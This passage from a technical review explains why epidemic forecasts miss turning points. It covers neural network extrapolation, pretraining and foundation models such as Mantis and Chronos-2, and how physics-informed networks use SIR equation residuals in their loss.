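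The teams later explained that they had expected the government to tighten restrictions, which it did on 27 March, and had considered possible seasonal effects. The case counts did not contain this information. The teams knew the national situation and built their expectations into the models.

MOCOS-agent1's average WIS for Polish cases was 30% lower than the ensemble's two weeks ahead, but 13% higher one week ahead. Bracher and colleagues attribute much of its advantage at longer horizons to this one turn.

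This is a single peak, and the explanation came afterwards. Cases also peaked within a week of the new restrictions, which is probably too soon for the restrictions to have been the main cause, given the delays that Reis and colleagues found. People may have become more careful earlier, and the Easter weekend made the case counts less reliable. The teams may therefore have been right partly for reasons other than the one they gave.

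A model can also catch a turning point because it predicts them often. The model ITWW-county_repro projected growth separately for each German county and added up the results. On 15 February 2021, it was the only model to predict that Germany's falling cases would start to rise, which they did about two weeks later. Cases in a few states had already risen slightly, so the local data may have contained a signal that was not visible in the national total. But earlier in the decline, the model had also predicted upturns that did not happen.

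### Variant data

The Alpha variant caused Germany's upturn in February 2021, and this kind of turn can be visible in advance. Suppose infections with an old variant are falling by 5% a day while infections with a new one are rising by 5% a day. Total infections keep falling until the new variant makes up half of them. If its share is now 10%, that will take about 22 days. The total alone gives little sign of the coming trough, but the new variant's share and the two growth rates determine when it comes.

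Forecasters had too little sequencing data to be sure of the timing. Germany's public health institute warned in February that its samples might not be representative. Only two of the models for Germany explicitly included the variant, both from 1 March, when cases were already rising. One of them, Karlen-pypm, immediately went from the most optimistic forecast to the most pessimistic.

Variant data are less informative about peaks. Keeling and Dyson examined the Omicron wave in England, where a routine PCR test could distinguish Omicron from Delta. By early December 2021, Omicron was growing about 0.4 per day faster than Delta. A model that assumed Omicron was otherwise like Delta predicted a peak of over 20,000 hospital admissions a day, far above the actual figure. Around 13 December, the difference in growth rates fell by about half in every region, which suggests a sudden change in behaviour.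 Omicron was also less severe than Delta. Even when the model estimated all of Omicron's properties, most of its projections matched the true peak only once they included data up to 11 January, and the downturn in admissions was obvious by mid-January.

### Wastewater and mobility

Infected people shed virus into sewage, often before they feel ill or take a test. *Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy* reports that peaks in wastewater came on average 5.2 days before peaks in reported cases. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (Alhassan, Karami and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 189 treatment plants in 2023–24, in which wastewater led hospital admissions in the United States by 2 to 12 days.

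Wastewater's lead over clinical data varies. *The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine*, a 2025 review, describes a study of two Canadian cities in which, after mass vaccination, wastewater's lead over hospital admissions fell from 10–14 days to 3–4 days, and its lead over new diagnoses fell from 5–10 days to none.

A lead does not guarantee a better forecast either. *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany* (Radermacher, Thiel and colleagues, 2025) found that wastewater led hospitalisations by up to 8 days between June 2022 and the end of 2023. Adding wastewater data to several statistical and machine learning models that predicted hospitalisations a week ahead did not significantly improve their accuracy, and the best model used only past hospitalisations. Accuracy was averaged over the whole period, so wastewater could still have helped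 in the few weeks around a turn.

Even then, wastewater would give only a short warning. Forecasters can recognise a wastewater peak only after the level has fallen for a few days, and many plants take samples only once or twice a week. If wastewater led cases by five days, forecasters would recognise its peak at about the time cases peaked. This would help them avoid predicting further growth after the turn, but to forecast four weeks ahead they would still have to predict the wastewater peak itself.

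Mobility data, such as phone records of how much people travel, could give earlier warning, because contacts change before infections do. *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025) reports that mobility predicts transmission better than web searches do. To date a peak, though, a forecaster would still need to know how much a given drop in travel reduces infections, and whether it is enough to bring Rt below 1.

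A method can predict a turning point only if the data, the assumed equations or outside information indicate when it will happen. When cases peak because too few susceptible people remain to sustain growth, the SIR equations cannot date the peak without an estimate of how many are left. If new restrictions cause the peak, the forecaster has to add a change in the transmission rate, β, and specify when it will happen. Adding the SIR equations to a neural network's training loss does not supply the number of susceptible people or the size and timing of the change in β.

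## Why do neural networks continue the trend, and does training on other outbreaks help?

Neural networks continue the trend partly because the training data do not determine what a network predicts after the last data point, and because the usual loss pushes its forecasts towards the average of the possible futures, which often keeps rising until the turn. Training on other outbreaks, real or simulated, can make forecasts more accurate on average, but there is little evidence that it helps networks forecast a turn before it begins.

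### After the last data point

A time-input network takes a date and returns the number of cases on that date. Developers fit it to one outbreak at a time, and most physics-informed networks work this way. A window-input network takes the case counts from recent weeks and returns the counts for the next few weeks, as in the training procedure described earlier.

Suppose a developer trains one of each on the SIR example with β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, using data that ends a week before incidence peaks. By then 15% of the population has caught the disease, and another 2.3% is catching it each day.

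For the time-input network, every future date lies outside the training range. The loss has no terms there, so two networks can fit the data equally well and give completely different forecasts. The forecast depends largely on the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies. The most common one, ReLU, returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. The output of a ReLU network that takes only the date as input is therefore a series of straight segments with a limited number of bends, and it stays straight after the last bend. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu et al.) shows that trained ReLU networks quickly become linear outside the training range. If the developer trains on the logarithm of cases, a straight line means exponential growth.

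The tanh function is S-shaped and levels off at both ends, so a tanh network eventually returns a constant.

The window-input network has a different problem. In all of its training windows, daily incidence grew by a factor of between 2.8 and 4.1 over the following week, so the network had no examples from which to learn to predict a fall.

The table uses simple formulas to show how each network might continue the curve, and real networks would vary. The ReLU network keeps the slope it has at the end of the data. The tanh network has a single unit, matched to the early and latest growth rates. The window-input network takes its own forecasts as input and repeats the latest weekly growth factor, 2.8.

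| Days after the data end | True incidence (% of population per day) | ReLU, time input | Tanh, time input | Window input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 7 (peak) | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| 14 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 19 |
| 21 | 1.1 | 7.8 | 5.3 | 53 |

None of the three forecasts shows a turning point. By the end of the second week, the window-input forecast implies more infections than there are people. Its inputs do not rule this out, because case counts alone do not show how large the population is. Many forecasters also rescale each window before using it, so that the same network can handle both towns and countries. Rescaling removes the absolute level of cases, which could otherwise help show how close an outbreak is to running out of susceptible people.

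### Squared error favours the average outcome

Most training minimises mean squared error. When the same input could lead to several futures, forecasting their average gives the lowest expected squared error.

Suppose there are 400 cases this week. Next week, cases will either double to 800 or, if the outbreak turns now, halve to 200. If the chance of a turn is p, the average is

800(1 − p) + 200p = 800 − 600p,

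which is above 400 unless p is more than two-thirds. A network that had learned the chances perfectly would therefore forecast a rise even if a turn was more likely than not. If the developer trains it on the logarithm of cases, the threshold drops to one half. As the previous section explained, early data rarely date a peak precisely enough to pass either threshold. Continuing the trend is then the best forecast by the network's own measure, so a missed turn does not always mean that the network learned badly.

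Averaging also flattens peaks. For example, three equally likely copies of the SIR incidence curve, timed a week apart, each peak at 3.5% of the population per day, but their average peaks at about 2.8%.

Many recent forecasters use a quantile loss instead, which trains the network to give a median and a range for each future week. The forecast can then include a possible fall, but it still does not give a date for the peak. With the same three curves, the daily median rises above 3%, dips to 2.5% on the middle date, and rises above 3% again, so it has two peaks even though each possible outbreak has only one.

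To forecast a peak date, a model has to produce whole possible curves and find the peak of each. Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model from Amazon, does not do this by itself, because it gives separate quantiles for each future step and cannot directly generate curves that are consistent over time (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, *Chronos-2*, 2026).

### Rare turns and compounding errors

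A four-week forecast includes a peak only if the forecast is made one to four weeks before the peak. With one peak a year, that is four of 52 weekly forecasts, or 8%. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (Jafari, Fox and colleagues, 2026) used about 20 years of weekly data on influenza-like illness from each of ten US regions. At that rate, each region would supply about 80 training windows whose forecast includes a peak, out of 1,000. The regions often peak in the same winters, so ten regions provide far fewer than ten times as many independent examples.

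The shape of outbreaks makes early warnings rarer still. Most of the more than 10,000 outbreaks collected in *IDOBE* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026) rose steeply and declined more slowly, so there are fewer weeks of data from before the peak than after it. Squared error partly makes up for this, because a missed peak causes some of the largest errors of the season and so has a large effect on training.

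Errors also compound when a model uses its own forecasts as input. If it overestimates the growth factor by 5% each week, its forecast will be 22% too high after four weeks. If it misses the first week of decline, it adds another rising week to its own input, which makes it more likely to forecast a further rise.

Jafari and colleagues measured this effect with two versions of an LSTM, a type of network that processes a series one step at a time. One version predicted a single week at a time and fed each prediction back in to predict the next, while the other predicted all four weeks at once.

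| LSTM version | Mean squared error, 1 week ahead | Mean squared error, 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds forecasts back in | 0.121 | 0.829 |
| Predicts all four weeks at once | 0.145 | 0.735 |

Predicting all four weeks together reduced the four-week error by 11%. But that error was still five times the one-week error, so compounding errors explain only a small part of why forecasts get worse at longer horizons.

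### Three ways a turn can be new

Before an outbreak first peaks, its data contain no turning point for a network to learn from. Whether training on other outbreaks can make up for this depends on what else is missing from the network's training data.

| What the training data lack | Example | Can other outbreaks help? |
|---|---|---|
| A turn in the current outbreak | A first wave that is still growing | Yes, if the network takes windows as input |
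| A turn in any series | Both networks in the example above | Yes, any completed outbreaks will supply turns |
| A turn with this cause or shape | A first national lockdown, when all the training data are from seasonal influenza | Only if similar outbreaks exist or can be simulated, and the inputs contain some sign of the turn |

Training on other outbreaks does little for a time-input network that takes only the date, because data from day 40 of one outbreak are little help in predicting day 40 of another. A window-input network can compare the current rise with similar past rises and learn how often such outbreaks turn within the next four weeks.

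This gives the network a probability of a fall, which may still be too low for it to forecast one. The two SIR outbreaks in the previous section differed only in population, and their early counts were almost the same. A network trained on a million such outbreaks could learn how common each population size is, but it could not infer an outbreak's population size from its early counts.

If no past outbreak turned for the same reason, developers can simulate outbreaks that do, but they must choose how often and when each cause of a turn occurs. If most simulated lockdowns start six weeks into an outbreak, the network will tend to forecast turns soon after week six, whether or not real governments act then. A network trained on simulations therefore depends on assumptions about transmission and behaviour, much as a mechanistic model does.

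### Tests on past outbreaks

IDOBE, the largest of these tests, contains 10,799 outbreaks of 13 diseases, from smallpox in 1910 to COVID-19 in 2025. Adiga and colleagues cut long surveillance records at the troughs, so each series contains a single wave lasting 8 to 52 weeks, plus four weeks at each end. They tested 11 models on forecasts one to four weeks ahead.

Nine of the models were neural networks. The researchers trained them on 60% of the outbreaks and tested them on a different 20%. The other two models were standard statistical methods. ETS (exponential smoothing) extends the recent level and trend, and ARIMA predicts each value from earlier values and errors. The researchers fitted these two separately to each outbreak, using only the weeks up to the forecast.

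The networks were generally more accurate over all four horizons. Accuracy was measured by the weighted interval score divided by the actual count, where lower is better. The networks N-HiTS and the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) scored 3.3, compared with 5.7 for ETS and 6.4 for ARIMA. But ETS did best before the peak, and TFT did best after it.

Cases were growing in most weeks before the peak, and extending the trend works well during growth, so the result for those weeks does not mean that ETS predicted turns. Dividing the error by the actual count also gives the most weight to weeks with few cases and the least to weeks near the peak.

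The test also gave the networks an advantage. Adiga and colleagues assigned outbreaks to the training and test sets at random, so a COVID-19 wave in one state could be in the test set while the same wave in a neighbouring state was in the training set. Successive waves in the same place can also overlap by up to eight weeks because of the extra weeks at each end. The training set therefore probably contained turns from many of the waves in the test set, but ETS still did slightly better before the peak.

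In real use, a network would have to forecast a wave that had turned in only a few places, or in none. IDOBE also leaves out much of what makes real turns hard to forecast. Adiga and colleagues acknowledge that single-wave series omit the repeated waves caused by policy changes, new variants and differences between places.

Jafari and colleagues tested more directly whether training on other data helps. They pretrained two networks on one dataset, trained them further on influenza-like illness data, and compared them with the same networks without pretraining. Both networks, PatchTST and iTransformer, are transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

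| Pretraining data | PatchTST, error 4 weeks ahead | iTransformer, error 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.722 | 0.784 |
| Influenza hospital admissions | 0.678 | 0.702 |
| COVID-19 deaths | 0.686 | 0.827 |
| M4, about 100,000 series from many fields | 0.677 | 0.736 |
| Road traffic in California | 0.684 | 0.784 |

Pretraining PatchTST on road traffic data helped about as much as pretraining it on either epidemic dataset. If pretraining had mainly taught it how outbreaks turn, the epidemic data should have helped much more. PatchTST probably learned general features of time series, such as how trends and cycles behave. The results for iTransformer are less clear. Pretraining on influenza admissions reduced its error by 10%, but pretraining on COVID-19 deaths increased it.

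The benefit of training on influenza admissions may also be partly an artefact. The admissions data covered roughly the last three seasons, and the test used the most recent part of the illness data. Unless the researchers removed the overlapping period, the networks had already trained on hospital data from the waves in the test. The study measured average errors, so it doesn't show whether any of the networks forecast a peak before it happened.

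### Foundation models

A time-series foundation model is a network pretrained on a very large collection of series from many fields. It can then forecast a new series without further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting. The perspective article *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics* discusses whether a single pretrained model could learn what outbreaks of different diseases have in common.

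General-purpose models already do well on average. *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on 40 public datasets covering eight diseases, including COVID-19, dengue and measles. For weekly data, the horizons were 4, 8 and 12 weeks. Two foundation models, Google's TimesFM and Chronos-2, had the lowest errors at every horizon, and their advantage was largest in the longest forecasts. Simpler methods such as random forests were competitive in short-term forecasts, and they sometimes did better on small datasets with many zero counts. In a smaller study, *Zero-shot forecasting of epidemics*, foundation models also did well on 11 datasets, with TimeGPT and TiRex performing best.

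Panja and colleagues trained each of the other networks in EpiCastBench for 50 passes through the data with mostly default settings, and they acknowledge that tuning could improve the results. Some datasets also had only 60 to 100 time steps, which puts networks trained from scratch at a disadvantage.

With 20 years of influenza data, however, a PatchTST trained only on that data did better than a pretrained model in tests by Jafari and colleagues. Its average error was 0.439, compared with 0.683 for the best version of an earlier Chronos model used without further training. Pretraining on general data therefore seems most useful when there is little local history.

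A foundation model can also score well because it was pretrained on the same weeks it is supposed to forecast, which is a serious concern with older public data. Such overlap is unlikely for Chronos-2, because the real datasets that Ansari and colleagues list cover subjects such as electricity, transport, weather and web traffic, and none is named as disease data. They also trained a version only on artificial series, built from components such as random trends and cycles, and it was nearly as accurate on general forecasting benchmarks.

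These artificial series contain many rises and falls, so Chronos-2 has had plenty of examples of turns, though none from epidemic equations.

Ansari and colleagues also tested Chronos-2 on acute respiratory infections and influenza-like illness in 31 European countries, from October 2024 to January 2026. They gave it the data available at the time of each forecast, before later corrections. It was about as accurate as the ensemble of RespiCast, the European forecasting hub, one week ahead and significantly more accurate at longer horizons.

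Forecasting all the countries together improved the results further. One possible reason is that waves reach countries at different times, so a peak in one can help predict a peak in another. If so, the model was using other outbreaks as input when forecasting, which is different from training on them. But the test covered only two winters, the second incomplete. The published comparison also averages over all forecast dates, so it does not show how much of the advantage came from the weeks around a peak.

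One study of foundation models did examine peaks. *Foundation models for time series forecasting and policy evaluation in infectious disease*, by Kalahasti, Faucher and colleagues, tested five models on diseases including influenza, RSV, chickenpox and dengue. Another version of the study, *Foundation time series models for forecasting and policy evaluation in infectious disease*, reports reliable estimates of peak timing months in advance.

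If so, these forecasts did predict turns before they began. But several of the diseases are seasonal, so the models could have taken the dates from past seasons alone, as with the CDC's winter COVID-19 scenarios. To show that it had learned more than the usual seasonal timing, a model would have to predict the peak date more accurately than the average of past peak dates does, especially in an unusual year such as the 2025–26 RSV season in the US.

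### Training on simulated outbreaks

Simulations can supply far more outbreaks than surveillance records, and training only on them removes the risk that the real outbreaks in the test were also in the training data. Simulations also give values that nobody can observe directly, such as the true number of infections. *Reservoir* (2026) describes a large simulated dataset that includes these values.

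The best-known model trained on simulated data is *Mantis* (Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues, 2025), which was trained on over 400 million simulated days and no real data. The simulations include diseases that spread between people, through insects and through the environment, with seasonal changes and public health interventions. The researchers then added under-reporting, delays and random noise to make the counts resemble real surveillance data.

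They tested Mantis on seven forecasting tasks covering six diseases. The table compares its error with that of an LSTM they retrained on real data at each forecast date. Both errors are divided by the error of the last-value baseline, so a number below 1 means the model did better than the baseline.

| Task | Mantis | Retrained LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths, US states | 0.65 | 1.37 |
| Influenza hospital admissions, local | 0.85 | 1.21 |
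| Dengue cases | 0.75 | 1.34 |
| Smallpox cases | 0.83 | 1.31 |
| Influenza-like illness | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| Scarlet fever cases | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Hepatitis B cases | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The LSTM did worse than the baseline on five of the seven tasks, while Mantis beat the baseline on all of them. This suggests that simulated outbreaks can make up for a lack of real ones. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the simulations, because the two models also differed in other ways. For COVID-19 deaths, for example, Mantis also used hospital admissions, which rise and fall before deaths do. Its error on that task almost matched those of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble (0.66) and the mechanistic model UMass-MechBayes (0.67).

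At eight weeks ahead, Mantis had a lower error relative to the last-value baseline than any Forecast Hub model had at four weeks. This comparison favors Mantis, because the baseline usually gets worse at longer horizons and so becomes easier to beat. But Mantis's raw error at eight weeks was also lower than the median Hub model's at four.

These scores cover whole series, not just turning points. In the clearest published example of a turning point, Mantis forecast the 2004 dengue surge in Alagoas, Brazil, with roughly the right peak height but 18 weeks too early. Dudley and colleagues attribute this error to a lack of additional data. A model can therefore learn the typical shape of an outbreak but not when the next one will come.

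They also tested Mantis on hepatitis B, a disease unlike any in its training data. Hepatitis B spreads through blood and can last for years, while the longest average infectious period in the simulations was 10 days. Mantis did about as well as the best other models. But the researchers point out that hepatitis B counts were fairly stable, with no large outbreaks. The test therefore shows that Mantis can forecast an unfamiliar kind of series, but not whether it can forecast a turning point with an unfamiliar cause.

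Other teams also train on simulations. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025) describes a network that learns a set of typical epidemic patterns from simulated outbreaks, then combines them to forecast real ones. SIR-INN, a physics-informed model covered in a later section, also trains on simulations.

Retrospective tests can overstate a model's skill even when its training data are entirely artificial. The people who built the Mantis simulator already knew how COVID-19 had spread and how governments had responded, and this knowledge could have helped them choose realistic settings. Forecasts of future waves avoid this problem. Mantis began contributing forecasts to a local hub in Michigan in the 2025–26 season, and according to *Reservoir*, public health agencies in several countries now use the model. If teams record these forecasts before each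 peak and score the predicted dates, they can test whether training on simulated outbreaks helps a network forecast a turn.

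## How does a physics-based loss work?

A physics-based loss penalises a neural network during training whenever its output does not satisfy a set of epidemic equations. A network trained this way is called a physics-informed neural network (PINN). Mantis uses such equations less directly, by training on outbreaks simulated with them. The penalty in a PINN can make a forecast turn before the data do, but only if the developer applies it to future dates. The date of the turn then depends on the equations and the estimated parameters.

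### Origin

Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis proposed the method in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)* (2017) for physics problems where measurements are scarce but the governing equations are known. They later combined that paper with a companion paper in a journal article, *Physics-informed neural networks* (2018).

One of their tests used a form of the Schrödinger equation that describes waves in optical fibres. They gave the network 50 measurements of a simulated wave, all from the starting time, and penalised it for breaking the equation at 20,000 random points spread over the whole period. The network reproduced the later wave with an error of about 0.2%.

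In that test, the researchers knew the exact equation, including its parameters. The companion paper, *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part II)* (2017), treats the parameters as unknown and estimates them while training the network's weights. The network recovered both parameters to within 0.5% from 2,000 noise-free measurements of a simulated fluid. But those measurements covered the whole period, so the network did not have to predict beyond them.

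An outbreak forecaster has both problems at once, because the parameters are unknown and there are no later measurements.

### Residuals and the loss

In the simplest epidemic version, the network takes a time t and returns three numbers, S, I and R. *Approaching epidemiological dynamics of COVID-19 with physics-informed neural networks* (Han, Stelz and colleagues, 2023) uses such a network with four hidden layers of 64 units each.

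To check the output against the SIR equations, the training program needs the rates of change dS/dt, dI/dt and dR/dt, which it gets by automatic differentiation. A network is a long chain of simple operations, each with a known derivative, so software can apply the chain rule through the whole network. If the output for I were a single tanh unit, I = a × tanh(wt + b), its rate of change would be aw × [1 − tanh²(wt + b)]. The result is exact for the network's own curve and doesn't require data at that time, so the program can calculate the rate of change for next month as easily as for last week.

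The residuals are what is left when these rates are put into the SIR equations:

r_S = dS/dt + βSI

r_I = dI/dt − βSI + γI

r_R = dR/dt − γI

If all three residuals are zero at every time, the network's output is a solution of the SIR equations. These equations have infinitely many solutions, including one with no infections, so the network also needs data to select among them.

The program calculates the residuals at a finite set of times, called collocation points. The developer chooses these times, and there need not be any data at them. If y₁ to yₙ are the observed values at times t₁ to tₙ, and τ₁ to τₘ are the collocation points, the total loss is

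Loss = (1/n) Σ [I(tᵢ) − yᵢ]² + α × (1/m) Σ [r_S(τⱼ)² + r_I(τⱼ)² + r_R(τⱼ)²].

The first part of the loss is the usual mean squared error. The second is the mean squared residual of the equations, multiplied by a weight α that sets how much the equations count relative to the data. The details vary. For example, *Physics-informed deep learning for infectious disease forecasting* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) weights each equation separately and adds a penalty for starting from the wrong initial state.

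This formula assumes that the data measure prevalence, I. If the data are counts of new cases, the developer can instead compare them with the fall in S over the same day or week, multiplied by the share of infections that are reported. Treating new cases as prevalence would bias β and γ, as in the forecasting model that Murph and colleagues corrected.

The formula also has no data for S or R. Surveillance usually measures only some of the quantities in the equations, a problem called partial observability. The penalty and the starting conditions then have to determine S. Han and colleagues instead calculated S for Germany by subtracting reported infections from the total population. If many infections go unreported, this method makes S too high and places the forecast turning point too late.

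### One training step

The developer starts with random weights and a guess for β and γ. Each training step then has five parts:

1. The program passes the observation dates and the collocation points through the network, which returns S, I and R for each.
2. Automatic differentiation gives the three rates of change at each collocation point.
3. The program puts these rates into the equations, using the current β and γ, to get the residuals.
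4. It calculates the loss from the data errors and the residuals.
5. It differentiates the loss with respect to every weight and with respect to β and γ, then changes each of them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The program differentiates the network's output with respect to time, then the loss with respect to the weights and parameters, which makes training slower. *Augmented data and neural networks for robust epidemic forecasting* (Dimarco, Ferrarese and Pareschi, 2025) reports a test on Italian data in which 50,000 passes took 205 seconds with a physics-informed network and 26 seconds with a network of similar size trained only on data.

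β and γ can move a long way during training. Han and colleagues started them at 0.25 and 0.15 for the German data, and after training on 30 days of data they were about 0.13 and 0.04.

### Why the penalty bends a rising curve

The data from the earlier SIR outbreak, with β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, might end about a week before incidence peaks. At that point 85% of the population is still susceptible, 6.9% is infectious, and prevalence is growing at 0.4 × 0.85 − 0.2 = 0.14 per day.

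Suppose that partway through training, the network fits these data well but predicts that prevalence will keep growing exponentially at 0.14 per day. Suppose also that β and γ are already correct, and that the network's S satisfies the first equation, so it falls as people catch the disease. The table compares this growth rate with βS − γ, the rate that the second equation requires. The residual r_I is I times the difference between the two rates.

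| Days after the data end | Infectious | Susceptible | Growth rate of the curve | Growth rate the equation requires | Residual (% of population per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9% | 85% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 7 | 18% | 61% | 0.14 | 0.05 | 1.7 |
| 14 | 49% | 26% | 0.14 | −0.10 | 11.6 |

The residual is zero at the end of the data because the exponential has the right slope there. By day 14 of the forecast, so few people are left to infect that prevalence should be falling by 10% a day, but the curve is still rising by 14%. With one collocation point per day over these two weeks, 98% of the r_I penalty comes from the second week, so the penalty is weak for the first few days.

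One way training could lower this residual is to keep S at 85%, so that the exponential satisfies the second equation. But S would then stay constant while people are being infected, which violates the first equation. That equation's residual would be 6% of the population per day on day 7 and 17% on day 14, so the total penalty would rise. If the developer had left the first equation out of the loss, the exponential would incur no penalty. Dimarco and colleagues say more generally that the loss must constrain every compartment, even if the developer only wants to forecast infections.

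Raising β to about 1.3 would also sustain the exponential on day 14. But it would make prevalence grow at a rate of more than 1 per day at the start of the outbreak, when the observed rate is 0.2, so the data error would rise sharply.

The only remaining way to reduce the loss is to flatten the curve for I. As training continues, the curve bends until its growth rate matches βS − γ at each collocation point. If training succeeds, predicted prevalence peaks at 15% of the population, 11 days after the data end.

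### Where the collocation points are

The penalty applies to the forecast period only if there are collocation points after the last observation. If the developer places them only at times that have data, the loss has no terms for later dates. The penalty still fixes the slope at the end of the data and helps to estimate β and γ, but the forecast depends on the network's activation function, as it would without the penalty.

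The right placement depends on what the network is for:

| Test | Data | Collocation points | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raissi and colleagues, Part I, Schrödinger equation | Starting time only | Whole period | Solve a known equation |
| Raissi and colleagues, Part II, simulated fluid | Whole period | Same points as the data | Estimate unknown parameters |
| Su and colleagues, simulated outbreaks | Training period only | Whole period, including the forecast | Forecast with unknown parameters |

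Placing the points only where there are data is reasonable for estimating parameters, but in forecasting, the equations would then provide little benefit after the last observation.

Published descriptions are not always clear about whether the physics penalty applies to the forecast period. Han and colleagues use one collocation point per day but do not state whether these continue past the last observation. Dimarco and colleagues write the data error and the physics penalty as sums over the same times, so their penalty, taken literally, would not apply to the forecast period. Without this detail, a comparison of a physics-informed network with an ordinary one is hard to interpret, because the equations may shape the forecast or only the fit to past data.

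If the loss applies the equations only up to the last observation, a developer can still forecast with them by solving the SIR model forward with a standard numerical solver, using the estimated β and γ. The solver then produces the forecast, and the network only estimates the parameters.

### Where the forecast gets its turn

Suppose the collocation points cover the whole forecast period, β and γ are constant, and α is very large. Any departure from the equations then increases the loss so much that the network's curve has to be a solution of the SIR model, and training finds the solution closest to the data. The conventional way to do this uses a solver instead of a network to solve the equations. The solver calculates the curve for each candidate β and γ, and the developer keeps the pair with the lowest error.

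The turning point in the forecast therefore comes from the equations and the parameter estimates. In a population of known size, an SIR outbreak cannot grow forever, so the penalty rules out the endless growth that an ordinary network might forecast, but it does not determine when growth will stop. β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 give the same early growth as β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2. The table shows what each pair implies if 6.9% of the population is infectious when the data end.

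| Estimated parameters | Growth rate when the data end | Days until prevalence peaks | Peak prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.4, γ = 0.2 | 0.14 | 11 | 15% |
| β = 0.3, γ = 0.1 | 0.17 | 16 | 30% |

Both curves have a residual of zero, so the penalty does not favour either. Only the data can distinguish them, which means a physics-informed network has the same difficulty as any other SIR model in predicting from early data when an outbreak will peak.

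The developer also has to supply the effective population, or the network cannot convert case counts into fractions.

If the penalty assumes a constant β, a forecast that correctly anticipated a lockdown next week would have a higher loss than one that ignored it, because the lockdown's effect on β would count as a violation of the SIR equations. Some developers let β vary over time, as Qian and colleagues do with a second network, but the forecast then needs future values of β, which the SIR equations do not provide.

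### What the weight α changes

With α = 0 or no collocation points, the result is an ordinary neural network. With a very large α, it is a conventional SIR fit. At intermediate values of α, the network can depart from the equations where they don't fit the data.

Letting the network deviate from the law helps when the law is only roughly right, as it always is in real outbreaks. Han and colleagues tested this with simulated data from a more complex model that includes asymptomatic infections. They trained a network with the SIR penalty, then solved the SIR equations separately using the β and γ it had learned. The network's mean squared error was 25–28% lower than that of the SIR solution. On German data, it was 12–14% lower in two of three tests and 2% higher in the third. The network and the solution used the same equations and parameters, so the network's lower error came from its freedom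 to deviate from those equations.

This freedom affects the forecast less than the fit. After the last observation, no data make the curve depart from the equations, so if β and γ are constant and training fully succeeds, the forecast obeys the SIR equations for any α above zero. A moderate α mainly lets the forecast start from a level that matches the latest data, instead of the level a single SIR curve would have reached by then.

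A better starting level does not correct the parameters. Suppose people cut their contacts shortly before the data end, so β falls from 0.4 to 0.2, with 85% of the population still susceptible. Prevalence then falls by 3% per day. With a moderate α, the network can follow this decline. But the loss allows only one value of β for the whole period, and if training settles on 0.3, the equations require growth of 0.3 × 0.85 − 0.2 = 0.055, or 5.5% per day. The network would fit the past downturn but forecast that prevalence will rise again.

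A lower α also makes it easier for the network to fit reporting noise as if it were a real change in the outbreak. Because nobody measures S, small violations of the equations can add up to a large error in S without increasing the data error. In the worked example, if the network's estimate of S had drifted to 80% instead of 85% by the end of the data, the forecast would still peak after 11 days, but at 13% of the population instead of 15%.

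α has no standard value. Qian and colleagues tuned it by hand and set it to 0.1 to bring the two parts of the loss to a similar scale. Dimarco and colleagues gave the two parts equal weight. Han and colleagues tried seven combinations of weights, but only over a narrow range, with the weight on the residuals between 0.43 and 1 times the weight on the data.

These values also can't be compared directly, because α depends on the unit of time. If a developer measures time in weeks instead of days, every rate of change is seven times larger and every squared residual is 49 times larger. An α of 1 with weekly rates has the same effect as an α of 49 with daily rates.

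Simulated data are a poor guide to choosing the weight α. In *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Rama, Santin and colleagues (2025) trained a network on solutions of the SIR model and found that changing α made no noticeable difference. This is expected because the data obeyed the equations exactly, so the two parts of the loss never conflicted. Han and colleagues likewise found that the weights hardly mattered for their simulated data, but they did affect the results for Germany.

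Data from the current outbreak do not help much in choosing α either. Before the turn, an exponential and an SIR curve may both fit the counts closely, so a good fit does not show which α will forecast better. The developer has to choose α using past outbreaks, which may have departed from the SIR equations for different reasons.

### Other ways to apply the penalty

In the basic method, the network describes a single outbreak, so it must be retrained whenever new data arrive. Qian and colleagues retrained theirs every week. Rama, Santin and colleagues (2025) avoid this by making the parameters inputs to the network. Their model, SIR-INN, takes t, β and γ and returns S, I and R. They trained it once, on simulated outbreaks, with collocation points spread over a range of times and parameter values. To make a forecast, they leave the weights unchanged, find the values of β, γ and the outbreak's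 starting date that best match the observed counts, and run the network forward.

Real data never enter SIR-INN's training loss, so training doesn't have to balance fitting the data against satisfying the SIR equations. Its forecasts are approximate SIR solutions, and the network is a fast substitute for a solver. The 2026 comparison by Rama and colleagues extends the method to 16 age groups with six compartments each, so the network has 96 outputs.

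A window-input network does not take time as an input, so automatic differentiation cannot directly give dI/dt. *EINNs* (2022), by Rodríguez and colleagues, solves this by training two networks. The first takes only time and has the usual physics-based loss. The second takes data such as COVID-19 and influenza indicators, and is trained with an additional penalty for differing from the first in its outputs and estimated rates of change. The second network therefore learns from the equations indirectly and can use current data in its forecasts.

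A related approach keeps an existing forecaster and trains an auxiliary one beside it. In the version that *SpatialEpiBench* (2026) tests, the loss is

The loss is the main forecast error plus three weighted terms: the equation penalty (weighted by λ₁), the auxiliary forecast error (λ₂), and the mean squared difference between the two forecasts (λ₃).

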